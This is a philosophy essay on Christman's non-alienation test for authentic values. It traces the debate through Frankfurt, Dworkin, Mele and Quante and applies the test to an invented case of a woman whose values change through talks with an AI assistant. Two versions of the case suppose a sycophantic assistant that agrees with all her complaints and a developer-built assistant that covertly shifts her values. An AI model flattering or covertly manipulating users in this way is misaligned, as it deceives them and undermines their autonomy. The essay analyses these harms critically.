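# Christman's hypothetical non-alienation test for values formed under AI influence

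## When a value counts as a person's own

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by values that are one's own. Philosophers usually divide it into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities that self-government needs, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. A value is authentic when it is the person's own and not merely one she holds. John Christman, a philosopher at Pennsylvania State University, has proposed a test for authenticity, under which a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it on reflecting, without distortion, on how she came to hold it. He published a first version in 1991, with upbringing, hypnosis and brainwashing in mind. How well the test handles values formed under the influence of an AI system is a newer and less settled question.

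Autonomy here means human autonomy. Engineers also call machines autonomous, but in a less demanding sense. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) call this functional autonomy, the capacity to operate without an outside agent's control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

Authenticity matters because, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*, nearly any judgement about a person's welfare, or about the worth of leaving her free to act, presupposes that her preferences are in some important sense hers. But parents, schools, friends and books shape everyone's values, so an account of authenticity can't demand that a value have no outside cause. It has to separate outside causes that make a value inauthentic from those that don't, without counting almost everyone's values as inauthentic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's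 *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Christman makes this a rough check on any theory of basic autonomy: most adults who are not severely ill or living under oppressive conditions should count as autonomous. Part of the reason is practical, since autonomy protects adults from other people's attempts to run their lives for their own good.

Autonomy is different from freedom to act. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a desire to leave her job, and she leaves it. No one stopped her from doing anything. Christman writes in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988) that talk of restraints does not apply here, because the problem is the desire, not an obstacle to acting on it. A person can also lack autonomy in only one respect, like an addicted smoker who runs the rest of her life well.

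### Endorsing one's own desires

The accounts that Christman set out to improve on came partly from the debate about free will. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire of a narrower kind, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that actually moves him to act. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel the craving for a drug to understand his patients better, while firmly wanting never to take it. His desire to feel the craving is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls a creature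 with no second-order volitions a wanton.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference this makes with drug addicts who share the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. He always fails, but by taking sides he makes that desire "more truly his own", and he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He would take the drug even if he wanted not to be moved by the craving, yet on Frankfurt's view he takes it freely, because he has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him.

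Philosophers usually call this taking of sides identification, which means endorsing one's own desire or trait. They call accounts based on identification hierarchical because the endorsement is one level above the desire.

Frankfurt's account does not consider where a desire came from. In a footnote, he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that both the addict and this other person may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He also sees no incoherence in another agent being responsible for a person's having a free will.

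Gerald Dworkin developed the same idea into a theory of autonomy, but he was more concerned with the origins of a person's motives. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) required a person to identify with the influences that motivate her, and required the identification itself to meet certain procedural constraints. His full formula, which Christman quotes, rules out influences that make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin called this second requirement procedural independence. It is difficult to apply because one has to distinguish the influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and "unacceptable social conditioning" among the obstructions, and leaves the theory to spell them out. Without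 a criterion for "unacceptable", the list mostly restates the problem. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, went further and argued that a person could satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous.

Identification also has a problem unrelated to where a desire came from. Identifying with a desire might mean only acknowledging it as one's own, but a person can also acknowledge a compulsion, or a prejudice somebody drilled into her. It might instead mean approving of the desire, but then, as Christman observes, nobody could have an autonomous desire she disapproves of, and an autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. Plenty of people are a bit vain or lazy and wish they weren't, but still regard those traits as their own. This is one reason Christman replaced identification with the weaker condition of not being alienated from the desire.

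### When the endorsement is itself implanted

The objection that most changed the debate concerns people whose endorsement of a desire has the same doubtful source as the desire itself. Christman describes a woman whose whole upbringing has taught her to see the life of a subservient housewife as her true calling. She wants that life and, on reflection, approves of wanting it. On a purely hierarchical account, her desires are as much her own as anyone's. But her conditioning produced both the desires and the approval, so the approval is poor evidence that the desires are hers. A hypnotist can create the same problem more quickly by planting a desire together with a second-order desire to have it.

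One might check the endorsement against a third-level endorsement, but the conditioning could have produced that too, and the same doubt applies at every higher level. If the checking stops at some level, everything below rests on an endorsement that nobody has shown to be autonomous. Christman calls this the ab initio problem, since autonomous desires would then have no autonomous foundation.

Frankfurt saw the threat of a regress in 1971. He answered that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and no further question arises. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that this was arbitrary, because second-order volitions are only more desires, and adding them to a conflict doesn't give any of the competing desires a special claim to be the person's own. In 1987 Frankfurt redefined a decisive endorsement as one made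 without reservation, in the belief that no further accurate inquiry would require a change of mind. Christman replied with the case of a hypnotist who also instructs the victim to go on identifying with the desire even after learning of the hypnosis. The victim then has no reservations, because the hypnotist has produced her certainty as well as her desire.

Watson proposed looking at what a person values rather than at the level of her desires. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing this, so he desires it without valuing it. The distinction explains why some urges seem foreign to the people who have them, but it helps much less when the value itself is in doubt. Watson also remarks that a person can dissociate herself from one set of ends and principles only from the standpoint of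 another set that she keeps. If somebody has tampered with the set she keeps, her criticism of the rest will be distorted too.

Marilyn Friedman, another critic of the hierarchy, noticed that the higher level can be the less authentic one. A woman may hate washing the dishes but make herself do it out of regard for a role that others have conditioned her to accept, and her grumbling seems closer to her real self than the principle does. Friedman therefore gave no level final authority, and held that a person is autonomous when her motives, intermediate standards and highest principles have become integrated with one another. Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* that conditioning can produce integration too, since a sufficiently thorough manipulator leaves behind a consistent set of desires and no grumbling. Requiring integration over a lifetime doesn't help, because a person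 who has been brainwashed severely enough may go on to live a coherent life along the lines her manipulators laid down.

Christman rejects the alternative of calling a value a person's own when there are objectively good grounds for holding it, whatever she thinks. He argues that a theory with this condition would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgements of actual people, and so would no longer be a theory of self-government.

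Hierarchy, decisiveness and coherence all describe how a person's mind is arranged, and two people can have the same arrangement after very different histories. On a historical account, whether a value is one's own depends partly on how one acquired it. Christman and Alfred Mele both defended accounts of this kind in the early 1990s. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) also favor a historical account, because what they call static accounts presuppose that a person formed her present values authentically, and they suspect that working with AI systems can shift values without the user noticing.

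Knowing that history matters doesn't tell us which histories are bad. Robert Young suggested in 1980 that a person should bring the processes of her socialisation to consciousness, and that she is autonomous if she can then shed the desires she would rather not have, or identify with motives she had not recognised before. Christman says this is close to his own view, but he again worries about the hypnotist, or any conditioning so strong that a person still identifies with a desire when she fully knows where it came from. An account that relies on reflection about the past therefore also needs a condition on the reflection, and Christman's requires that nothing distort it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that it is not clear that a focus on personal history can avoid the objections to accounts based on inner reflection.

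### Procedure and content

Apart from the appeal to objective reasons, all of these accounts are broadly procedural. On them, whether a value is autonomous depends on how it was formed or whether it would survive reflection, not on its content. Substantive accounts add a limit on the content, or on the circumstances in which a person may choose. On some of them, a preference for living under another's command is not autonomous, however freely and clear-headedly the person arrived at it. Christman objects that "autonomous" then applies only to ways of life the theorist already approves of. Defenders reply that procedure alone cannot explain why people care about autonomy. Freyenhagen, in *Autonomy's Substance*, considers the usual way of drawing the distinction confused, and for liberal societies would rather ask whether reasonable people could accept the values that an account of autonomy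 implies.

Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, stresses that procedural conditions on reflection are rather strict, and he doubts that the victims of oppression who figure in these arguments would meet them. His approach may well imply that the subservient housewife's values are not her own, but the reason would be that her upbringing impaired her ability to reflect. A woman with a different past could hold the same values and pass the test.

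### One case in three versions

The following case is invented. Ruth is in her thirties and close to her family. She phones her mother most evenings, spends Sundays at her parents' house, and once turned down a job abroad to stay near them. For a year she talks to an AI assistant several times a week, often about these ties. By the end of the year she values independence over closeness to her family. She has mostly stopped spending Sundays with her parents and has applied for another job abroad. When she thinks about the change, she approves of it without reservation, and it fits with the other things she now wants.

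All of that holds in every version, and only the history varies. A theory based only on whether Ruth endorses the value, or on how well it coheres with the rest of her present outlook, must therefore give the same verdict each time.

In version A, the assistant gave her sound arguments for independence and for staying close, and she weighed them. She might never have changed her mind without the assistant. Is the value her own if she reached it through good arguments that a machine supplied?

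In version B, the developer had trained the assistant to please its users, and it agreed with each complaint Ruth made about her family. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Ruth did not know about it and thought she was getting a second opinion. Nobody was trying to change what she cared about. Is the value her own if it grew out of agreement she mistook for judgement?

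In version C, the developer wanted users to care more about independence and less about their families, and built the assistant to bring that about. Ruth didn't know this. The case doesn't specify what the assistant told her, so its arguments could have been identical to those in version A. Does the developer's intention bear on whether the value is Ruth's own, or does only the effect on her conversations and thinking matter?

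## Christman's conditions and how he revised them

Whether Ruth's new value is her own depends partly on which version of Christman's test we use. In 1991 he asked whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire, but by 2005 he asked whether she would disown the desire itself once she knew about the process. A person can answer yes to one question and no to the other, and Ruth might well do so in versions B and C of her case.

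### The 1991 version

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman set out three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. she did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
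3. her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman uses "desire" broadly here, for motives, values and any other favourable attitude towards a state of affairs.

The first condition covers both people who noticed a desire developing and people who didn't. Most people acquire most of their values without paying much attention. A man who picked up his father's ambition over twenty years may never have thought about it, so the test depends on how he would have reacted if he had.

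Someone who watches a new desire develop and doesn't object, because a hypnotist has told her not to, fails the second condition. Christman also uses this condition to try to stop the regress of endorsements. He requires only that the person's lack of resistance be free of certain influences, not that she endorse it as well. Schnieder (2012) writes in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption* that Christman had influences such as hypnosis and drugs in mind, and that in 1991 he thought their absence was enough to give the person's reflection its authority.

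The third condition requires only modest rationality. A person's beliefs must not obviously contradict one another, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers teaching to law and law to medicine, she also prefers teaching to medicine. Christman does not require a complete ranking of preferences, as theorists of rational choice often do, because he thinks most people have never ranked everything they could want. He also does not assume that people can see all of their own motives. If someone needs therapy before she can reflect on a motive, he says, she needs therapy to be autonomous with respect to it.

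Christman argued that for any process a critic might name, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants that process to form her choices. A mild example is a smoker who asks a hypnotist to remove her craving. His test is therefore relative to the person and doesn't rely on a list of forbidden influences. Whether a desire formed by a given influence is a person's own can differ from one person to another.

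### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

The Canadian Journal of Philosophy published Mele's criticism and Christman's reply in the same 1993 issue. Mele mainly objected that Christman had described only one part of autonomy. Weimer explains in *Beyond History* (2009) that Mele distinguished between developing a desire autonomously, possessing it autonomously, and being autonomous with regard to its influence on one's actions. Christman's 1991 conditions concern only how a desire develops.

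Mele's example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain phenomena directly. She succeeds, and later concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised. She judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but by then she can't.

Alice seems to meet all three conditions. She paid close attention to the development of her desire, wanted it to develop, and had thought the matter through. Nothing later can change how the desire developed, so it would count as autonomous for as long as she had it. Mele thinks this is plainly wrong, because a self-governing Alice would do what she judges best and get rid of the desire. He proposed the further condition that a person possesses a desire autonomously during some period only if, during that period, she either can shed it or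 does not rationally judge it best to do so.

Mele also complains in a note that the third condition requires rationality only of past reflection, whether actual or hypothetical. A person who was clear-headed when a desire developed could be thoroughly irrational now and still satisfy the condition. Christman had told Mele in correspondence that he wanted the condition to require minimal rationality in the present too, which Mele called "a step in a promising direction". This change doesn't help with Alice, because she is already rational in the present, but her present rational judgement has no effect on the desire.

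Mele dropped his shedding condition from his full 1995 theory. According to Weimer, that theory treats a person's possession of a value as compelled if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and is practically unable to shed it as a result. These capacities include assessing and revising her own values. Mele therefore judges an influence by what it did to the person's capacities, while Christman judges it by what she would think of the value after learning about the influence.

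In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that his focus on desires had been too narrow, since a person can also be autonomous, or fail to be, with respect to values, character traits and tendencies. He was less willing to include defects of motivation in the theory, and suggested that they belonged more with positive freedom, a person's power to put her desires to good effect.

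He also admitted two problems that he did not try to solve there. First, the test is partly hypothetical, and what a person would have thought if she had reflected could depend on irrelevant accidents, such as a headache or a recent quarrel with the person who influenced her. Second, people can judge a trait and its origins differently. Christman's example is that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher subjected him to.

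The piano example is a more serious objection than its tone suggests. The pupil would have resisted the lessons if he had thought about them at the time, and may in fact have done so. The 1991 wording would then fail to show that his love of playing is his own, however much he enjoys it now. Alice is the opposite case, since she approved of how her desire came about but now rejects the desire. In both cases, a verdict based only on the process ignores what the person thinks of the result. Schnieder uses a similar pair of cases, a strict religious upbringing and a freely chosen addiction, and says that Christman's 2009 book accepts the objection.

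### From the process to its result

By 2005 Christman had revised his conditions so that the person has to reject the trait. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he says that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would cause her to disavow it and become deeply alienated from it. Alienation means roughly that she would feel and judge the trait to be a constraint and want to repudiate it.

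Christman's example is a woman devoted to revolutionary activities. She discovers that she is still devoted to them only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her and she suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her revolutionary attitudes on realising this, her autonomy is clearly in question. The example also shows why the test has to be hypothetical. Before the discovery she couldn't reflect on what had happened to her, so her sincere approval of the cause was weak evidence that her devotion was her own.

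The torture alone doesn't determine whether the belief is her own. Suppose another woman with the same past recovers the memory, hates her captors, and still believes that the revolution is just. She would presumably fail the 1991 version of the test, because she would have resisted the process, but she could pass the 2005 version as long as the torture hadn't also left her unable to consider other ideas. It is hard to rule this out without also telling people with painful childhoods that nothing they learned there can be theirs, though letting her pass may seem too generous to her captors.

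Christman makes the point with a milder case. He imagines thinking that his upbringing was too restrictive while accepting the way he turned out, because it wasn't so restrictive that he wants to disavow the traits it gave him. The test concerns his attitude to those traits given their history, not his attitude to the history alone, although a harsher upbringing might have changed his view of the traits too.

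The revised test also gives a better answer about Alice. She knows where her desire came from and now wants to be rid of it, so it no longer counts as autonomous just because its history is innocent. In the 2005 chapter, Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to change the characteristics she feels alienated from. His reason is that an unwilling addict can see all the deficiencies of his life and still be unable to resist his cravings.

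This requirement is close to the one that Mele proposed in 1993. Neither philosopher requires people to be able to shed values they are content with. A mother who could not stop caring about her children if she tried can still be autonomous, provided she doesn't want to stop. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman takes the same view in his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. He argues that some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to make autonomy depend on being able to reject them.

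Weimer thinks Christman gave up the historical approach with these changes. Weimer calls the revised theory counterfactual but "historically sensitive", because the verdict depends on how the person would respond to her history and no longer directly on the history. He doubts that such a theory can handle "psychological twins", two people with exactly similar minds. One acquired her mind in the ordinary way, and a neurologist implanted the other's against her will. A person's response to her history depends on her present mind, and the twins' minds are the same.

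The objection is less decisive than it first appears, because the twins would reflect on different histories. One would learn about her school and friends and the other about the neurologist, and identical minds can respond differently to different facts. But a thorough neurologist could implant values so central to the victim's outlook that nothing she learned about their origin would alienate her from them. The twins would then respond alike, and only the requirement that nothing distort the reflection could distinguish them. The revised theory therefore has to use that requirement to draw much of the distinction that the original theory drew from the history itself.

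### The five conditions of 2009

Christman's fullest statement of the test is in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes it whole. It concerns a person's autonomy relative to some characteristic, which will here be a value. In paraphrase:

1. She can form effective intentions to act on the value, and has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills that this takes.
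2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
3. If she engaged in sustained critical reflection on the value, over a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it,
4. she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable autobiography organised by her diachronic practical identity, meaning the values and commitments that organise her life over time.
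5. No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection that the test imagines.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern competence. Christman calls his account of competence "clearly incomplete", and he is mainly interested in authenticity, which conditions 3 to 5 cover. Minimal rationality is still required, but Schnieder places it among the competences. A person could therefore lack autonomy with respect to a value because she cannot act on it effectively, even if nothing suggests that the value isn't her own.

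Conditions 3 to 5 are not separate hurdles. Condition 3 states a supposition, condition 4 states what would follow from it, and condition 5 restricts the supposition. Together they make a single conditional:

> If she reflected critically on the value in light of its history, under a variety of conditions and without distortion, she would not be alienated from it.

The test can be written as (R ∧ ¬D) □→ ¬A, where R means that she reflects in this way, D that the reflection is distorted, and A that she is alienated from the value. The box-arrow means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The ordinary "if … then" of elementary logic would not work here, because it is true whenever its first part is false, so everyone who has never reflected on her values would pass automatically. Christman clearly does not intend this, since he denies autonomy to a person who can reflect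 but never does, and who acts blithely on traits that she would find unacceptable if she did.

The test applies only to what Christman calls "basic organizing values and commitments", which guide a person's deliberation and choices over long periods. It covers Ruth's preference for independence over closeness to her family, because that preference affects where she lives, what work she takes and how she spends her Sundays, but it doesn't cover a liking for a new kind of tea. The line isn't always so clear. Schnieder points out that one can't tell which values are basic without looking at a person's whole outlook, which makes it difficult to test a value on its own.

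The phrase "over a variety of conditions" was not in the 1991 version. Schnieder explains that the person would have to repeat the reflection in different circumstances and reach the same result each time, which would show that the result expresses her settled character. This partly answers the worry that Christman left open in 1993, since an accident of mood or timing is unlikely to recur in every setting. But Christman's formula doesn't say how varied the conditions must be, or what follows if the person would be alienated from the value on some occasions and comfortable with it on others.

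The person doesn't have to carry out any of this reflection. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this makes the requirement too weak, since someone could live in "the deepest dogmatic slumber", never ask what a good life is, and still have full autonomy. The reviewer also has a political objection. Christman wants autonomy to support a person's right to speak for herself, but if the reflection is only hypothetical, other people can in principle work out its result for her.

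The first objection seems stronger against the test as an account of autonomy than as an account of authenticity. Someone who has never examined her love for her sister may not be fully autonomous, but the love can still be hers. Schnieder reads Christman as allowing for such cases, since a person can show that she accepts a value by living by it without conflict, as long as her unreflective way of life isn't a product of repression or manipulation. The political objection is harder to answer, and it becomes more pressing when an observer claims to know a person's reactions better than she does.

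### Whether the conditions are necessary or only sufficient

After listing the five conditions, Christman says that they are "meant generally as sufficient conditions for autonomy", a remark that Quante quotes. Someone who fails them could therefore still be autonomous, just as many Canadian citizens were born elsewhere even though birth in Canada generally suffices for citizenship. "Generally" also leaves room for people who meet the conditions but aren't autonomous, just as the children of foreign diplomats can be born in Canada without becoming citizens.

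Taken strictly, the 2009 test states only a sufficient condition for autonomy. If a person is competent and would be comfortable with a value after sustained, informed and undistorted reflection, she is generally autonomous with respect to it. If she would be alienated from it, the test doesn't establish that she lacks autonomy, because the value might still be hers on some other basis.

Elsewhere, Christman treats non-alienation as necessary for autonomy. He says of the revolutionary's case that a person "cannot be labeled autonomous" if she would disavow the trait on learning its history. Later in the same chapter, he writes that the agent must not repudiate the characteristic if she is to be autonomous. His criticism of purely hierarchical accounts also depends on being able to say that some values, such as those implanted by the hypnotist, are not a person's own, and a test that could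 only confirm that values are her own couldn't show this.

Quante accordingly reads non-alienation as a necessary condition for autonomy, while accepting Christman's remark that the whole set of five conditions is meant to be sufficient. These claims are compatible, because conditions can be sufficient together while one of them is also necessary. On this reading, a person who would be alienated from a value is not autonomous with respect to it, but failing to meet another part of the formula need not show that she would disown the value. She may lack the skills to act on it, nobody may have an adequate description of its history, or her reactions may vary so much that there is no clear answer to whether she would be alienated from it.

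Quante thinks it implausible that a person loses her autonomy with respect to a trait just because she judges it negatively. He argues that critical self-evaluation is an exercise of autonomy, whether the verdict is good or bad. In his view, her autonomy is threatened if she cannot get rid of the trait, or if the judgement divides her so much that she can no longer act. He notes that Christman sometimes says something similar, as when the 2009 book calls a person heteronomous (not self-governing) if she feels alienated from a characteristic and cannot get rid of it.

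Distinguishing autonomy from authenticity resolves part of this disagreement. Suppose Ruth learns how she came to value independence so highly, rejects that value and goes back to spending Sundays with her parents. She governs herself in doing so, as Quante would insist. But the value may never have been her own, and that would still matter for judging what she did while she held it, such as applying for the job abroad.

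Quante would replace the list of conditions with a presumption that people are autonomous unless someone gives sufficient reasons to doubt it in a particular case. He argues that nobody can be sure of having identified every threat to autonomy, so nobody can give a complete list of necessary and sufficient conditions. The proposal fits well with Christman's cautious remark about sufficiency, because a person who hasn't been shown to pass the test would still count as autonomous until someone gave a specific reason to doubt it. It leaves open whether a year of conversations with an AI system is such a reason.

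### Ruth's case under the conditions

Ruth appears competent in all three versions, since she has acted effectively on her new value and nothing in the case suggests that she can't reflect on her motives. Her present approval of the value is not enough to pass the test, because she hasn't yet considered the value in light of an adequate account of the past year.

In version A, where Ruth weighed sound arguments on both sides, she already knows most of the relevant history. She meets the 1991 conditions, since she attended to the change and didn't resist it. She would very probably meet the 2009 conditions too, because little in this history would turn her against the value. It makes no difference that she might never have changed her mind without the assistant, just as it would make no difference if a persuasive book had changed it. But the verdict still depends on Ruth's own response. Another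 woman might find it intolerable that a machine had any part in loosening her family ties. If that feeling lasted through sustained reflection and led her to repudiate the value, the value would fail the test, even if the conversations had been the same.

The revisions matter most in Version B, with the sycophantic assistant. If Ruth had noticed at the time that the assistant agreed with every complaint, she would probably have stopped trusting it and perhaps have resisted the change in herself, in which case she would fail the 1991 conditions. The 2009 conditions depend instead on what she would think of the value now. She might say that the flattery was embarrassing but that she needed to leave home, much as Christman accepts the results of his strict upbringing. Or she might say that she only came to care so much about independence because she mistook agreement for judgement, which is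 closer to the revolutionary's reaction.

The facts of the case don't settle which of these Ruth would say, and even someone who knew her well could apply the test's terms in more than one way. She was close to her family for more than thirty years and has valued independence more highly for less than a year. If her diachronic practical identity consists mainly of the older commitments, the new value will seem out of place in her autobiography. If it already includes the past year, the value may fit. Her reaction might also change with the setting, so that she regrets the value on her mother's birthday and is glad of it after a family argument. Perhaps she would feel uneasy about it without wanting to give it up, and Quante complains that Christman never makes clear whether mild alienation counts or only the deep kind. Her reaction also depends on whether an adequate description includes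 only the fact that the assistant agreed with her, or also that it would probably have agreed just as readily if she had complained of living too far from her parents.

Few people would knowingly let a company change their values as the developer does in version C, so Ruth would probably fail the 1991 conditions whatever she now thinks of independence. Under the later versions of the conditions, resenting the developer isn't enough to fail them. She could be furious about the plan and still find the arguments persuasive when she goes back over them. The developer's intention can affect the verdict through her reaction to learning of it, if an adequate description of the history has to mention it. The intention could also matter indirectly, if the design that carried it out left her unable to assess the value normally.

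The assistant's arguments may be identical in versions A and C. Ruth could therefore pass the test in version A but be alienated from the value in version C only because she has learned that somebody wanted her to have it. If non-alienation is necessary for a value to be her own, the value is hers in version A but not in version C, although the conversations were the same. If Christman's conditions are merely sufficient, her alienation in version C doesn't settle whether the value is her own.

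## What alienation means in the test

Whether Ruth passes Christman's test depends on how much she can dislike her new value, regret it or feel torn about it before she counts as alienated from it.

Christman defines alienation in detail in his 2005 chapter. A person alienated from a trait has a negative feeling about it, such as regret or dismay. The trait motivates her only weakly, or leaves her in conflict. She feels constricted by it, "as though by an external force". She also feels a need to repudiate it, so she wants to change it as far as she can and resist its effects. His example is an involuntarily acquired addiction. The addict may keep taking the drug, but he regards the craving as distant from himself.

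Christman combines feeling with judgement because he doesn't want to picture the autonomous person as a detached thinker who inspects and judges her desires. He also joins the parts of the definition with "and", so on a literal reading a person is alienated only if all of them apply. Ruth might feel sad whenever she thinks of the Sundays at her parents' house, but if she doesn't feel constricted by her independence and doesn't want to be rid of it, she isn't alienated from it.

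In the 2009 wording, which Quante quotes, an alienating value "cannot be sustained as part of an acceptable autobiographical narrative". Sustaining a value takes more than giving it a place in the story. A man who spent his twenties in a cult can tell a coherent life story that includes his devotion to its leader as a mistake he recovered from, but he can't continue the story with that devotion as one of the things he lives by. "Acceptable" is vaguer. It has to mean more than coherent, but it can't mean free of regrets, or hardly anyone would have an acceptable autobiography. Quante points out that Christman also expects other people to be able to make sense of the person's reaction, which gives outsiders some room to question it.

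### Between endorsement and acknowledgement

Non-alienation is weaker than wholehearted identification because a person can live with a trait that she doesn't fully endorse. Christman thinks that everyone has some inner conflict, and that an ironic acceptance of it is inevitable and perhaps healthy. For example, a father who laughs at himself for being too competitive when he plays cards with his children doesn't fully endorse his competitiveness, but he isn't alienated from it.

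Non-alienation is also meant to be stronger than acknowledgement. An unwilling addict acknowledges his craving but repudiates it. In 2005, Christman illustrates the point with someone who admits that a trait is part of her identity and does *not* want to repudiate it. She would satisfy both conditions, so her case can't show that one is stronger than the other. He presumably meant someone who admits the trait but wants to repudiate it.

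Christman also requires that a person be able to shed what alienates her, which the addict can't do. Ruth comes closer to meeting this requirement, since nothing stops her from phoning her mother tonight. But she can change her behavior more easily than what she cares about, and if she came to reject her new value, it might still influence her for months. Christman doesn't say how quickly a person must be able to shed a value.

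### Quante's objection

Christman gave up identification because it was ambiguous and, on its stronger reading, too demanding. Its replacement, non-alienation, should therefore have one clear meaning, and ordinary people should be able to meet it. Quante agrees that wholehearted identification is too much to require, but he objects that non-alienation has the same faults.

Quante argues that "alienation" has two meanings in the test, because Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. In the mild sense, a person is alienated from a trait if she doesn't affirm it wholeheartedly. She is deeply alienated if she condemns it so vehemently that she no longer functions as a unified person. If a value fails the test only when the person is deeply alienated from it, almost every value passes, including many that people would gladly be rid of. If any alienation is enough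 for a value to fail, it passes only when the person affirms it wholeheartedly, which is the demand Christman set out to avoid. Quante thinks it more charitable to read Christman as excluding only deep alienation, but he concludes that the test is then too weak.

Quante also complains that Christman moves between the two extremes and neglects the cases in the middle. To describe those cases, he distinguishes six possible results of reflecting on a trait. The table compares these results with three requirements a theory might impose.

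| Result of reflection | She must affirm it wholeheartedly | She must not reject it | She must not be deeply alienated from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She affirms it wholeheartedly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| She approves of it, with reservations | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| She thinks it doesn't matter either way | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| She leaves the question open | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| She rejects it | Fail | Fail | Pass |
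| She rejects it so deeply that she can no longer act as an integrated person | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Christman's best reply is to adopt the middle requirement, that the person must not reject the trait. Quante overlooks it because he uses "alienation" in two ways himself. He counts any lack of wholehearted approval as alienation when he argues that excluding all alienation would be too demanding, but he equates alienation with rejection when he lists the six results. If alienation means rejection, a test that excludes all alienation still passes everyone who has reservations, doesn't care or can't decide, so it is much less demanding than the view it replaced. This meaning is also closer to Christman's own description of an alienated person, who is "actively derisive" of some aspect of herself and wants to resist it.

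The reply doesn't clear Christman of wavering. In 2005 he also says that an alienated person can't present "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others, which describes a far more serious condition than merely rejecting a trait. And if every rejection counts as alienation, a lazy man who sincerely wants to stop being lazy fails the test, although Christman meant to allow that people's faults can be their own even when they disapprove of them. The autobiographical condition helps distinguish the lazy man from the cult member. The lazy man can reject his laziness and still recognise it as a lasting part of a life he finds acceptable on the whole, while the cult member can't do the same with his devotion. They differ in whether the trait has a place in a life they could go on living, which needn't depend on how strongly they dislike it.

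Christman takes a different approach to the threshold in *Coping or Oppression*, his chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). He compares two athletic women who can no longer walk after accidents. Abby, who had trained for marathons, is despondent for a time, then returns to an old interest in writing and becomes an accomplished author of short stories. Bernice turns to alcohol and painkillers and isolates herself from her friends. She uses her wheelchair every day but can't see her life in it as worth having.

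Christman explains the difference by what he calls reflexive self-affirmation. When a person acts as a writer or a mother, her action normally confirms for her, without her having to think about it, that this is a worthwhile thing to be, and so gives her a further reason to go on. She is alienated when acting on her identity no longer has this effect, as with Bernice. Self-affirmation only requires her to accept who she is enough for her values to keep giving her reasons to act, and Christman stresses that she doesn't have to celebrate it.

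This gives Quante some of the detail he wanted about the middle cases, since mild regret usually leaves a person's reasons intact. But the new definition concerns an identity more than any single value, and it doesn't mention how the identity came about. If Ruth's independence gives her plenty of reasons and she likes the person she has become, she isn't alienated in the 2014 sense, whatever the assistant did. Christman still describes his approach as historical, so it makes more sense to add self-affirmation to the 2009 conditions than to replace them with it.

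Quante also claims that rejecting one's own trait can be an exercise of autonomy. That claim needs a separate answer. In his view, the threat to autonomy comes from being unable to get rid of the trait, which raises a further question about determinism, or from being too divided to act, but never from the judgement that rejects the trait.

Quante is right about judgements that people actually make, but Christman's test also covers people who have not yet reflected. The revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of her torture hasn't exercised her autonomy by rejecting her devotion, because she hasn't rejected it. She still organises her life around something she would disown if she knew where it came from. The hypothetical rejection is a sign that something is wrong now, even though actually rejecting the devotion would be an exercise of self-government.

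### Jude's love for his cousin

A clear definition of alienation would still be of limited use if people became alienated from the wrong things. Christman raises this problem himself, with an example from Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue. He breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving and is jealous when he sees her with another man. But he has an estranged wife, Arabella, and because of his strict Christian upbringing he believes he owes her fidelity. So when he reflects on his feelings for Sue, he describes them to himself as a friend's concern for a relative. According to Christman, this reflection profoundly alienates Jude from his emotions, and his love, rather than his reflection, reveals his true nature.

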